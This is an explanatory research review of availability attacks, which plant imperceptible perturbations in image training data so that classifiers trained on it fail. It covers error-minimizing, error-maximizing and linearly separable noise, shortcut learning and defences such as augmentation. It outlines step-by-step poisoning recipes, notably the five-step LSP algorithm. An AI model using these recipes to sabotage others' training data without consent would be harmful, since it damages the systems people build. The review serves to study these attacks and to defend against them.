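# Shortcut learning as an explanation of availability attacks on training data

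## What are availability attacks, and what is a shortcut?

An availability attack is a change to a training dataset that makes any model trained on it perform badly in general. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures, for example as "dog" or "truck". The attacker adds a perturbation to every training image, too small for a person to notice, and leaves the labels unchanged. Someone else then trains a network on the altered images. The network learns to label almost all of them correctly, so training appears to have gone well, but it often does little better than guessing on ordinary photographs, and sometimes worse.

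The usual motive for an availability attack is to protect data from being used without consent. Companies collect pictures from the internet in bulk, and *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mentions one that gathered more than three billion face images without consent for commercial face recognition. A person or website could, in principle, perturb photos before posting them so that they still look good but are worthless as training data. The result is therefore also commonly called an unlearnable dataset. Some papers, such as *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), call the person who adds the perturbations the defender. "Attacker" refers to the same role whatever the motive, and a network trained on the perturbed data is called a poisoned network.

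### The attacker's problem

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, set out typical rules for an availability attack. The attacker can perturb every training image but does not know the victim's choice of network, initial weights or training method. The victim then trains a new network from scratch. The lower the network's clean test accuracy (the share of unperturbed test images it labels correctly), the stronger the attack.

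The labels have to stay correct, so the attacker cannot relabel the dogs as cats. Each perturbation also has to stay within a norm budget. The standard budget is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. Some papers instead limit the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the overall length of the perturbation, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes after colour values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

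Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Random guessing gets 10% of its test images right. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, gets about 94% or 95% right after training on clean images.

Availability attacks are easy to confuse with two better-known attacks. An adversarial example is an image perturbed at test time to fool a trained network. A backdoor attack alters the training data, but it leaves the network accurate on clean images and causes errors only when a trigger pattern appears.

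Written as an optimization problem, the attacker's aim has two levels:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta(\delta)),\, y\big) \right]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ training images, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation the attacker adds to the image. The symbol $\delta$ stands for all the perturbations together, and $\Delta$ for the set of perturbations the norm budget allows. The network $f$ has weights $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the network's prediction gets further from the label. Clean images come from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it.

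The constraint describes the victim, whose training finds the weights $\theta(\delta)$ with the lowest total loss on the perturbed images. The maximization describes the attacker, who wants those weights to have the highest possible loss on clean images. The attacker does not modify test images, so $\delta$ affects the attacker's objective only through the learned weights $\theta(\delta)$.

This problem is hard to solve directly. To improve the perturbations by one small step, the attacker would need to know how a tiny change in them would alter the weights at the end of training, which means differentiating through the entire training run. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, attribute the lack of efficient attacks on deep networks to this two-level structure. The victim's training problem can be solved exactly for simple models such as support vector machines,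 but attacks computed on those models do not carry over to deep networks. Practical attacks therefore approximate the objective or replace it with an easier one, usually with the help of a surrogate network that the attacker trains in the victim's place.

### Three ways to build the perturbations

One approach keeps both levels and approximates them. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) built DeepConfuse, which uses a generator network to produce a perturbation within the budget for each image. In each round, they train a fresh surrogate on the perturbed images and record its steps. They then replay the steps, adjusting the generator at each one so that the surrogate's next update will make it worse on clean images. After 500 rounds, the accuracy of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 falls from 77.28% to 28.77%. Yuan and Wu avoid training a surrogate. For extremely wide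 networks, theory gives the average prediction after training time $t$ as $K_{VD}K_{DD}^{-1}(I-e^{-\eta K_{DD}t})Y$, where $K_{DD}$ holds a similarity score for every pair of perturbed training images, $K_{VD}$ holds the scores between held-out clean images and the training images, $Y$ holds the training labels and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The attacker can differentiate this formula directly with respect to the perturbations. The similarity score is the "neural tangent kernel", which gives the attack its name. In their code repository, Yuan and Wu report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 92% to 33%, though in tests reported in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026), several newer attacks do better.

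Error-minimizing noise is designed to lower the training loss rather than raise the loss on clean images. Huang and colleagues solve $\min_\theta \min_\delta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta), y_i)$, so the surrogate's weights and the perturbations are both chosen to minimize the loss. On CIFAR-10 they train the surrogate for ten steps, then go through the dataset and update each image's perturbation with twenty steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves it in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss and clips it whenever it leaves the budget. They repeat this until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. A ResNet-18 trained on the result scores 19.93%. Their rationale is that training works by correcting errors, so an image whose error is already near zero leaves the network with nothing to learn. But the loss is near zero for the surrogate's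 final weights, whereas a victim starts from random weights, for which the loss is high, and must learn something to lower it. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) later added a third level to the optimization to withstand adversarial training, a defence in which the victim keeps perturbing the images during training.

Error-maximizing noise is instead chosen to raise the loss. Fowl and colleagues train a surrogate on clean data, freeze its weights at $\theta^*$ and solve $\max_\delta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*), y_i)$ with 250 steps of PGD. This is the standard way to make adversarial examples, except that the images then go into a training set under their correct labels. A ResNet-18 trained on them scores 6.25%, below the 10% expected from a network that had learned nothing, so it has learned something misleading. It correctly labels 99.99% of the perturbed training images,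 but only 6.16% of the same images without their perturbations. A few months earlier, Huang and colleagues had reported that noise of this kind did not stop the network from learning, but they took 20 steps, which was probably too few. In Fowl's tests, ResNet-18 scores 76.35% with a one-step attack, 16.53% with 50 steps and 6.25% with 250.

### One pattern per class, or one per image

Perturbations can also be class-wise or sample-wise. With class-wise perturbations, the attacker adds the same pattern to every image of a class, so image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ becomes $x_i + \delta_{y_i}$, and CIFAR-10 needs ten patterns. With sample-wise perturbations, each image gets its own pattern and becomes $x_i + \delta_i$, so CIFAR-10 needs 50,000 patterns, one per training image.

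Whether class-wise or sample-wise noise works better depends on the method. In *SoK*, a review of unlearnable data, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) find that error-minimizing noise often protects data better when it is class-wise, while error-maximizing noise is typically more effective when it is sample-wise. Huang's results for error-minimizing noise agree. On CIFAR-10, class-wise noise lowers ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.42%, slightly below the result for sample-wise noise. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, it lowers accuracy to 3.95%, compared with 14.81% for sample-wise noise. However, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) point out in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* that anyone can remove class-wise noise by averaging the images of a class to recover the pattern, then subtracting it.

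The distinction matters most for plain random noise, which uses no surrogate or optimization. If the attacker draws fresh noise for each image within the 8/255 budget, ResNet-18 still reaches about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (Fowl and colleagues measured 90.52%). If the attacker instead draws one random pattern for each of the ten classes and adds it to every image in that class, accuracy drops to around 10%, which is no better than guessing.

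Any explanation of availability attacks has to account for this contrast. You cannot tell from a single perturbed image which of the two procedures produced it. The noise is equally strong in both and hides equally little of the dog or the truck, so the damage cannot come from degrading the images. The procedures differ in that only the class-wise noise predicts the label.

Class-wise random noise is better as a demonstration of the principle than as a way to protect photos, because its effect, though real, is less reliable than the round numbers suggest. Huang and colleagues found that a network trained on this noise learns useful content first and loses it later, so stopping at about the fifteenth pass through the data avoids most of the harm. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested the noise with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, which is no tighter than the usual setting, since uniform noise within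 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ norm of almost exactly 1 on a CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 18.45%, but VGG-19, an older convolutional network, kept 81.98%. At half the budget, ResNet-18 reached 93.76%, as good as training on clean data.

### Shortcuts

The class-wise patterns seem to act as shortcuts, an existing term for features that predict the label in training but not on the data one cares about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognize cows well in typical settings but fail when the cow is on a beach. Most cows in the training photos stood on grass, so grass predicted the label "cow", and the networks came to rely on it.

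They also give a toy example in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of simple training images, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Because position and shape both predict the label, nothing in the training data indicates that shape is the intended feature. A small network trained on these images accurately classifies new ones with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons swap positions, its accuracy falls to chance because it has learned where the shapes are rather than what they look like.

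An availability attack can be read as a shortcut planted on purpose, and some of the evidence for this reading predates the name. Feng and colleagues fed their poisoned CIFAR-10 network the perturbations alone, without the images. It gave the right label for 78.57% of perturbations made from training images and 72.98% of those made from test images, which it had not seen. The second figure matters more because it helps distinguish a shortcut from overfitting. Geirhos and colleagues describe overfitting as memorizing details of the training examples that don't help even on new data of the same kind. The DeepConfuse noise does help on new data of the same kind, as long as the perturbation is present. The network fails when the perturbation is missing, much as the cow detector fails when there is no grass.

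The comparison with grass is inexact, because grass is easy to see and got into the photos by accident, while the perturbations are artificial and nearly invisible. Each image also still contains its original content, which networks trained on clean images learn from very well. The usual explanation for why a network would rely on the perturbations instead is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simpler predictive features even when more complex ones are available. If a faint repeated pattern and the shape of a dog both predict the label "dog", a network with this bias will rely on the pattern.

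For class-wise noise that answer is easy to accept, since one fixed pattern per class is about as simple as a feature can get. The optimized sample-wise attacks are harder. No pattern repeats from one image to the next, and Huang and colleagues took it that such noise had no explicit correlation with the label. Nor did anyone design these attacks to plant a shortcut by the same route. Fowl and colleagues compared several of them on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18 as the victim:

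| Perturbation | What the attacker optimizes | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 94.56% |
| Random, fresh for each image | Nothing | 90.52% |
| DeepConfuse | Higher loss on clean images after training | 31.10% |
| Error-minimizing | Lower loss on the perturbed training images | 19.85% |
| Error-maximizing | Higher loss on the perturbed training images | 6.25% |

The exact ranking deserves some caution, because the comparison comes from the inventors of the winning attack, who say that their untargeted figures are for one of their better poisoned datasets. It is surprising that the attacks in the last two rows both work. Error-minimizing noise makes each training image easier for the surrogate and error-maximizing noise makes it harder, so one would expect at least one of them to leave the victim unharmed. To explain this, Yu and colleagues looked for a property that the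 perturbations share despite their opposite objectives. Their candidate was linear separability, meaning that a single linear layer, given only the raw values of the noise, can identify the class of almost every perturbation.

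## What is the evidence that linearly separable noise is enough?

Yu and colleagues had the clean images, which a victim never has, so they could isolate each perturbation by subtracting the clean image from its perturbed copy. They flattened each perturbation into a vector of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each), rescaled the vector to length 1 and gave it the label of the image it came from. This produced a dataset of 50,000 perturbations in ten classes. They then tested how simple a model could be and still learn to classify them.

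### Fitting a linear model to the noise

The simplest model they tried computes one score per class,

$$s_k(\delta) = w_k \cdot \delta + b_k,$$

and picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the constant $b_k$ and the weights $w_k$, one weight for each of the 3,072 values. The model has no hidden layer, so it cannot find an edge or an ear wherever one happens to appear. It can only add up weighted pixel values. Yu and colleagues also tried a small network with one hidden layer of 30 units. These are the shares of the training data that each model classified correctly:

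| Training data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Neural tangent noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-maximizing noise | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Error-maximizing noise, targeted | 100.0% | 100.0% |

(The targeted version pushes the surrogate network towards a chosen wrong label instead of merely away from the right one.)

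Although these are training accuracies, the linear model cannot have simply memorized the noise. A linear classifier can fit arbitrary labels only for a few points per dimension, and here there are about sixteen. When the same model is trained on the same number of clean images, it gets half of them wrong. The perturbations of a class must therefore have something in common that a weighted sum can detect, even though no two are the same. For error-minimizing noise, this contradicts what Huang and colleagues had assumed.

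Yu and colleagues tested whether the perturbations are linearly separable only because the surrogate networks used to compute them have ReLU activation functions. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that within each small region of input space, its output is a linear function of the pixels. They replaced ReLU with the smooth function Tanh in the surrogates and computed the noise again. The linear model fitted 100% of the error-minimizing noise, 92.7% of the error-maximizing noise and 100% of its targeted version, almost exactly as it had with ReLU.

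Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurement in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* with a longer fit and a wider set of attacks. A linear model again fit error-minimizing, targeted error-maximizing and neural tangent noise with 100% accuracy, compared with 53.88% for clean images. These three kinds of noise differed widely in strength. A ResNet-18 scored 7.96% after training on the targeted error-maximizing noise, 24.56% on the error-minimizing noise and 40.78% on the neural tangent noise. They also found that autoregressive noise is an effective attack even though a linear model cannot separate it.

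The linear separability these perturbations share is only correlated with the damage. It could be a by-product of the optimization, with something else doing the harm. Yu and colleagues also tested the noise alone, whereas the victim's network trains on images with noise added. Because they rescaled every perturbation to length 1, their test would give the same result for noise a thousand times weaker, which could hardly do any harm. The test therefore doesn't show whether a pattern is easy to learn when it is faint and added to a photograph. For the simplest kind of noise, one can work this out by hand.

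### Why a faint pattern is easy to read

Suppose the attacker gives each class one pattern $v$, with each of its 3,072 values set to $+8/255$ or $-8/255$ by coin flip. We can look for the pattern in an image by multiplying the two value by value and adding up the results. This is the dot product, which a linear model computes.

If the pattern is there, each of its values meets itself. Every term is then positive and nothing cancels:

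$$v \cdot v = 3072 \times \left(\tfrac{8}{255}\right)^2 \approx 3.02$$

If a different class's pattern $v'$ is there instead, the terms are equally large but their signs are random, so most of them cancel. What remains is typically

$$|v \cdot v'| \approx \sqrt{3072} \times \left(\tfrac{8}{255}\right)^2 \approx 0.05$$

The two patterns are equally faint to the eye, but the matching one scores more than fifty times higher.

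The photograph underneath is the bigger source of interference because its pixel values are much larger than the noise. Its terms also mostly cancel, since the coin flips were independent of the photograph. If the pixel values are typically around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the photograph adds or subtracts about $\frac{8}{255} \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.87$. That is enough to cause an occasional mistake but usually too small to outweigh a score of 3.02.

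The matching score grows in proportion to the number of values, while the interference grows only with the square root of that number. A change of 8/255 is hard to see at any single pixel, but a linear model adds up 3,072 such changes. The pattern is therefore even easier to detect in larger images. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the same calculation gives a matching score of about 148 and interference of about 6.

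Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, added random patterns of plus or minus 8/255 to the CIFAR-10 training images and used the patterns as the weights of a linear classifier. Without any training, the classifier labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 perturbed images correctly.

They also prove a theorem about when this must work. Suppose a dataset has $N$ images in $C$ classes, each image has $d$ values between 0 and 1, and every value of every class pattern is independently $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ with equal probability. Then the perturbed dataset (the images with the patterns added, not just the patterns) is linearly separable with probability at least

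$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right)$$

The proof follows the arithmetic above. With high probability, the dot product of any image with any pattern is smaller than $d\epsilon^2/3$, and the dot product of any two different patterns is smaller than $d\epsilon^2/4$. The correct class then scores more than $d\epsilon^2 - d\epsilon^2/3 = \frac{8}{12}d\epsilon^2$, while any wrong class scores less than $d\epsilon^2/3 + d\epsilon^2/4 = \frac{7}{12}d\epsilon^2$, so the correct class has the highest score for every image.

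The theorem assumes almost nothing about the images, but this generality makes its bound weak. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, $d\epsilon^2/18$ is only about 0.17, and the lower bound on the probability is roughly minus 845,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same number of images and classes, each image would have to be a little over 290 by 290 pixels before the bound rose above zero. The bound fails at CIFAR-10's size because the proof needs all 500,000 products of an image with a pattern to stay below about 1.01, when a typical value is 0.87. The theorem does establish the trend that separability becomes certain as images get larger or the noise gets stronger. For small images, the support comes from the experiment.

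A second theorem covers blocky patterns, in which all values within a region are equal and the regions vary independently. Its formula replaces $d$ with the number of regions, $k$. Since $k$ is much smaller, the bound is even less informative for realistic patterns. In practice, blocky patterns are still separable. With just sixteen regions, a trained linear model fits 99.87% of the perturbed images.

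Both theorems assume class-wise noise. For the optimized, sample-wise attacks nobody has a comparable proof to lean on here, and the evidence is again a measurement. Zhu and colleagues trained linear models on complete perturbed images and varied the budget:

| Noise added to CIFAR-10 | None | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen-region patterns, class-wise | 46.53% | 67.85% | 89.06% | 98.32% | 99.87% |
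| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 46.53% | 76.63% | 93.15% | 99.87% | 99.99% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 46.53% | 55.44% | 61.29% | 69.03% | 78.49% |

How well a linear model fits the perturbed images is a better measure than how well it fits the noise alone, because it accounts for the strength of the noise and because the victim trains on these images. The two measures agree for ordinary error-minimizing noise at the full budget, but they differ for the robust variant, which is meant to withstand adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could fit 100% of that noise on its own, while a linear model classifies only 78.49% of the perturbed images correctly. The attack still reduces a ResNet-18's accuracy to about 25%. Error-maximizing noise behaves similarly. A linear model fits 82.48% of the perturbed images on CIFAR-10 and 37.41% on CIFAR-100, where it fits 31.71% of the clean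 images.

Zhu and colleagues also have a theorem for a victim who uses adversarial training. If class patterns with budget $\epsilon$ make a dataset linearly separable, then an attacker with budget $\epsilon + \eta$ can make it separable even after the victim has shifted every pixel value by up to $\eta$. The attacker does this by moving each value of each pattern $\eta$ further from zero. If linear separability is enough, the attack's success should depend on the difference between the two budgets, which can be tested.

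They tested error-minimizing noise with a budget of 8/255 against increasingly strong adversarial training. Clean test accuracy was 10.13% when the victim's budget was 2/255, 18.64% at 3/255 and 69.92% at 4/255. The general pattern fits the theory, but the attack weakens at a smaller victim budget than one would expect. At 4/255 the budgets still differ by 4/255, and error-minimizing noise of that strength makes 99.87% of the dataset separable. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that some suitable noise exists but not that error-minimizing noise is suitable. It does suggest that the percentage a linear model can fit is only a rough guide to the damage.

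### Building separable noise from scratch

If linear separability is what makes these attacks work, then noise with no other special property should also work. Yu and colleagues tested this in the second half of their study by generating linearly separable perturbations (LSP) without using a surrogate network, optimization or the images themselves.

They started from a recipe that Isabelle Guyon devised for a 2003 competition on feature selection. Programmers know it from scikit-learn's *make_classification*, a function in a popular software library that generates artificial classification problems. The recipe puts each class in a cloud of points around its own corner of a hypercube, the many-dimensional version of a cube. If the sides are long compared with the width of the clouds, a flat boundary separates any two classes. For CIFAR-10, the algorithm runs as follows:

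1. For each image, draw a random point from a standard normal distribution. The point has one coordinate per patch of the future noise. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the published pseudocode allows five patches in each direction, which makes 25 coordinates (it leaves colour aside).
2. For each class, draw a random 25-by-25 matrix and multiply all the points of the class by it. This stretches and tilts the cloud, so that every class has its own covariance, meaning its own way in which the coordinates vary together.
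3. Pick an unused corner of the hypercube for each class and move the cloud there. A hypercube in 25 dimensions has more than 33 million corners, so ten classes do not get in each other's way.
4. Copy each coordinate 64 times to fill a uniform patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Put the patches side by side and crop the result to 32 by 32.
5. Scale each piece of noise down to the norm budget and add it to an image with the same label.

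The noise looks like a coarse mosaic of faint squares. It is sample-wise because every image gets a different mosaic, but all the mosaics in a class are variations on the same corner from step 3. In this respect it is closer to class-wise noise than the optimized attacks are. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear model on LSP images, its weights nearly reproduced the original patches.

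LSP noise is limited to an $\ell_2$ norm of $\sqrt{3072} \times 6/255 \approx 1.30$. The other attacks can change every pixel value by up to 8/255, which allows a norm of up to 1.74. LSP therefore has a tighter limit on overall size, but it can change individual values by more than 8/255, so the comparison is only roughly fair.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise scored 13.54% on clean test images. That is worse for the victim than error-minimizing noise (19.93%), DeepConfuse or neural tangent noise. Only error-maximizing noise (6.25%) did more damage. The effect was not peculiar to one network or dataset. In the table below, the first number is the accuracy after training on clean images and the second the accuracy after training on LSP images:

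| Dataset | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.4% → 18.1% | 96.2% → 8.0% | 96.4% → 7.8% | 96.7% → 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% → 28.3% | 94.7% → 13.5% | 94.8% → 14.9% | 95.0% → 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.5% → 10.9% | 74.8% → 9.0% | 75.2% → 8.4% | 76.5% → 7.6% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 79.1% → 10.7% | 79.7% → 11.0% | 82.4% → 10.8% | 82.9% → 14.7% |

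In the last two rows, guessing among the hundred classes would get 1% right, so a network that scores 9% or 11% has still learned something useful about the images, though it has missed most of what it would have learned from clean data. Huang and colleagues found that a victim could escape class-wise random noise by stopping training early. That does not work here, because accuracy on clean images stays low throughout training.

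Yu and colleagues generated LSP noise in under three seconds for each of three datasets, including ImageNet, on an ordinary CPU. On a GPU, error-minimizing noise for CIFAR-10 took them about 3,500 seconds and error-maximizing noise about 4,100, or roughly an hour each, and both took around eight hours for the ImageNet images. LSP is faster because it only multiplies some small matrices, whereas the other two attacks run a deep network forwards and backwards many times for every image.

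The optimized attacks could in principle succeed because of something specific to deep networks, which the surrogate finds and the victim shares. LSP cannot work this way because it has no surrogate, which also reduces the compute it needs. The only information LSP noise carries about the training set is the label of each image.

Later measurements also show a large drop in accuracy, but its size varies. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports 14.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the original result. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the same budget and got 25.75%. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports 23.92% for LSP with a somewhat smaller budget of 1. LSP therefore probably leaves the victim with 14 to 26% accuracy, which makes it about as strong as error-minimizing noise. This is still remarkable, because LSP noise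 is generated without using the images.

Ren and colleagues also shuffled the perturbations among the images of each class, so that every image received noise made for a different image with the same label. Shuffling doesn't change the set of perturbations and their labels, so the noise remains just as separable. If only the separability of the noise mattered, the attack should work equally well after the shuffle.

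The shuffle barely changed accuracy for LSP (14.07% before, 13.59% after), as one would expect of noise that was never tied to particular images. For error-minimizing noise, accuracy rose from 15.88% to 30.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.59% to 21.63% on CIFAR-100. So error-minimizing noise gets part of its strength from the match between each perturbation and its own image, which a linear fit to the noise cannot detect. But most of its effect on CIFAR-10 remains after the shuffle, since a network that scores about 31% has still lost two thirds of its normal accuracy. Only the link between noise and label is left to explain that loss.

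LSP noise also works on images it was not generated for. Ren and colleagues added noise generated for CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers. LSP noise held accuracy to 9.58%, close to the 8.46% with noise generated for the house numbers. Error-minimizing noise transferred less well, with accuracy rising from 11.64% with noise generated for the house numbers to 27.59% with noise generated for CIFAR-10.

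### Separable noise that fails

Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for an availability attack. Taken literally, this claim is stronger than their experiment supports, because the success of LSP shows only that some linearly separable noise works. Sufficiency would require all of it to work, and their paper contains a counterexample.

In one experiment, the researchers left out step 4. Instead of copying 25 coordinates into patches, they generated one coordinate for every pixel value and used the points directly as noise. All other settings stayed the same, so the noise still came from clouds around the corners of a hypercube. They used it as another instance of Guyon's separable data. But networks trained on it with the usual random crops and flips kept high accuracy on clean SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, so the attack failed on all three datasets.

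Crops and flips are forms of data augmentation. Each time an image comes up in training, the victim shifts it slightly at random and mirrors it half of the time. The usual CIFAR-10 recipe pads the image by four pixels on every side and cuts out a 32-by-32 window, which gives 81 positions, or 162 with mirroring. The noise moves with the image. If neighbouring values in the noise pattern are unrelated, a one-pixel shift makes it a different pattern for a linear model. In the earlier arithmetic, the dot product with the original drops from 3.02 to about 0.05. A mosaic of 8-by-8 squares changes much less. After a one-pixel shift, seven eighths of it still matches the original, and the average over all 81 positions is about half.

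Yu and colleagues tentatively give a similar reason, that copying introduces local correlation like that of natural images. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because plain class-wise random noise has no patches either, and it lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy to about 10%, usually under the same augmentation. A convolutional network applies its filters at every position, so it can learn to detect a fixed piece of noise wherever a crop has moved it.

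The covariance step may account for the difference. Multiplying a point by a random matrix makes each new coordinate a sum of as many random terms as there are coordinates, so its spread grows with the square root of that number. Going from 25 coordinates to 3,072 makes the spread about eleven times larger, while the corners stay the same distance apart along each coordinate. A linear model can compensate by summing over the whole image, but a small filter cannot, because within any small window the variation between images is now much larger than the part of the noise that the class shares. The failure still shows that separability in the raw pixel values was not enough, but if this explanation is right, removing the patches changed two things at once, so shifts alone may not have defeated the noise.

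Linearly separable noise must also be strong enough to work. Any set of ten different class-wise patterns is linearly separable, however faint, yet class-wise random noise at half the standard $\ell_2$ budget did not harm a ResNet-18, as described earlier.

The victim's choice of augmentation can also undo noise that does have patches. LSP resists several stronger augmentations better than error-minimizing noise does. When Yu and colleagues blanked out a random square of each training image, accuracy stayed at 10.6% with LSP, compared with 18.9% with error-minimizing noise. Blending pairs of images raised accuracy to 39.5% with LSP and 57.4% with error-minimizing noise. LSP also resists JPEG compression, which mostly discards fine detail and so leaves large uniform squares in place. Liu and colleagues found that at medium compression quality, LSP held accuracy to 34.72%, the lowest of the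 eight attacks they compared. But converting the training images to grayscale, together with crops and flips, raised accuracy to 82.79%, not far below the 88.84% of a network trained on clean grayscale images. Much of the pattern evidently lies in the differences between colour channels, which grayscale conversion removes.

A stricter version of the claim, that the noise must remain linearly separable in the augmented images the network trains on, seems too strong. Zhu and colleagues tried to detect perturbed datasets by checking whether a linear model can fit them. They found that crops and flips easily destroy linear separability, so the check fails even for attacks that still work well under crops and flips. However, a network with one hidden layer could still fit every kind of noise they examined. They could not use a deeper network for the check, because a network with three layers fits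 clean images too well to distinguish them from perturbed ones.

The attack seems to depend, then, on whether a very simple network can still detect the noise after the victim has processed the images. Zhu and colleagues tested this with the heavier augmentation common in self-supervised learning, which resizes crops, changes colours and sometimes removes them. The two-layer network then fitted only 27.28% of the images with error-minimizing noise, no better than the 27.41% it managed on clean images. A ResNet-18 trained on the noisy images with the same augmentation scored 75.62% on clean test images, up from 10.09% without the defence. With the sixteen-region patterns, the small network could still detect some of the noise, fitting 35.20% of the images, but the ResNet-18 recovered just as well, from 19.86% to 77.20%.

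## Do patterns that networks learn faster do more damage?

Timing the victim's own network is a more direct way to measure how easy the noise is to learn than checking whether a small network can fit it. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) did this in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, using 25 perturbed versions of CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on each for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and recorded the first epoch after which the training loss was below 0.5. A network that guesses among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, while one with a loss of 0.5 typically gives the correct label a probability of about 61%. The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary. They found that the sooner a network reached it, the lower its highest accuracy on clean images was.

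Patterns that networks learn faster plausibly do more damage because they leave a weaker training signal for learning other features. With the usual loss, the push towards the correct label is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network already gives that label. An untrained network has $p \approx 0.1$, so the push is 0.9. Once the network has learned a pattern that raises $p$ to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, and the network is unlikely to learn any features of the dog that it hasn't already picked up. In their later paper on autoregressive noise, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues similarly suggest that a network finds an easy signal early and uses it as a shortcut, but may learn a complicated one only after it has extracted useful features from the images.

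### Peak and final accuracy

The study measures damage by peak accuracy, the highest accuracy on clean test images after any of the 100 epochs. Most papers report final accuracy, measured after the last epoch. The difference matters because people who train networks usually test them on held-out images during training and keep the version that does best. An attack that does its harm late in training therefore fails, even if the victim doesn't suspect an attack.

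Error-maximizing noise is the clearest case. With the researchers' copy of Fowl's 250-step attack, final accuracy was 8.15%, the lowest among the 25 datasets. But the network had reached 57.30% at epoch 8, so a victim who stopped training then would have had about seven times the final accuracy. With class-wise noise made of four coloured blocks, final accuracy was slightly higher, at 11.45%, but accuracy never rose above 24.51%. Final accuracy was below 15% on eight of the 25 datasets, and peak accuracy on those eight ranged from 24.51% to 70.20%.

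Zhu and colleagues later made a similar comparison, taking the highest accuracy across four learning rates (the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step). Six kinds of noise appear in both studies, and their peaks come out in the same order except that the two versions of error-minimizing noise change places:

| Noise | Peak (Sandoval-Segura) | Final | Peak (Zhu) | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
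| Four blocks, class-wise | 24.51% | 11.45% | 32.06% | 13.90% |
| Sixteen blocks, class-wise | 24.54% | 20.32% | 35.81% | 19.86% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 33.22% | 19.19% | 49.03% | 10.01% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 33.77% | 32.83% | 40.80% | 10.09% |
| Error-maximizing | 57.30% | 8.15% | 62.03% | 7.19% |
| Random, class-wise | 66.58% | 11.64% | 79.30% | 11.02% |

On CIFAR-100, which attack is stronger depends on whether it is judged by final or peak accuracy. Error-minimizing noise reduced a ResNet-18's final accuracy to 1.00%, which is chance level, but its peak accuracy was 34.66%. Four-block noise gave a higher final accuracy, 3.95%, but a lower peak, 13.17%.

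Zhu's experiments are also good evidence that the noise is easier to learn than the images. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the network did not train properly on clean CIFAR-10, but it fitted perturbed training sets perfectly. Oddly, peak accuracy on clean images was much higher at this rate than at 0.01. Peak accuracy therefore depends on how the victim trains as well as on the noise.

It also depends on the victim having clean images to test on. Someone who collects perturbed photos and sets aside a tenth of them for testing will test only on perturbed photos. In Zhu's tests of seven kinds of noise, the poisoned networks correctly labelled at least 99.97% of test images that carried the same kind of noise. The victim's check would reveal no problem and could well favour the late versions of the network, which are the worst on clean images. Peak accuracy is therefore better read as the result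 against a well-equipped victim.

### Blocks and waves

Fourteen of the 25 datasets contain synthetic class-wise noise that the researchers designed to be easy for convolutional networks to learn. These networks seem to favour local features and low frequencies (gradual changes across the image), so the researchers made one family of noise for each.

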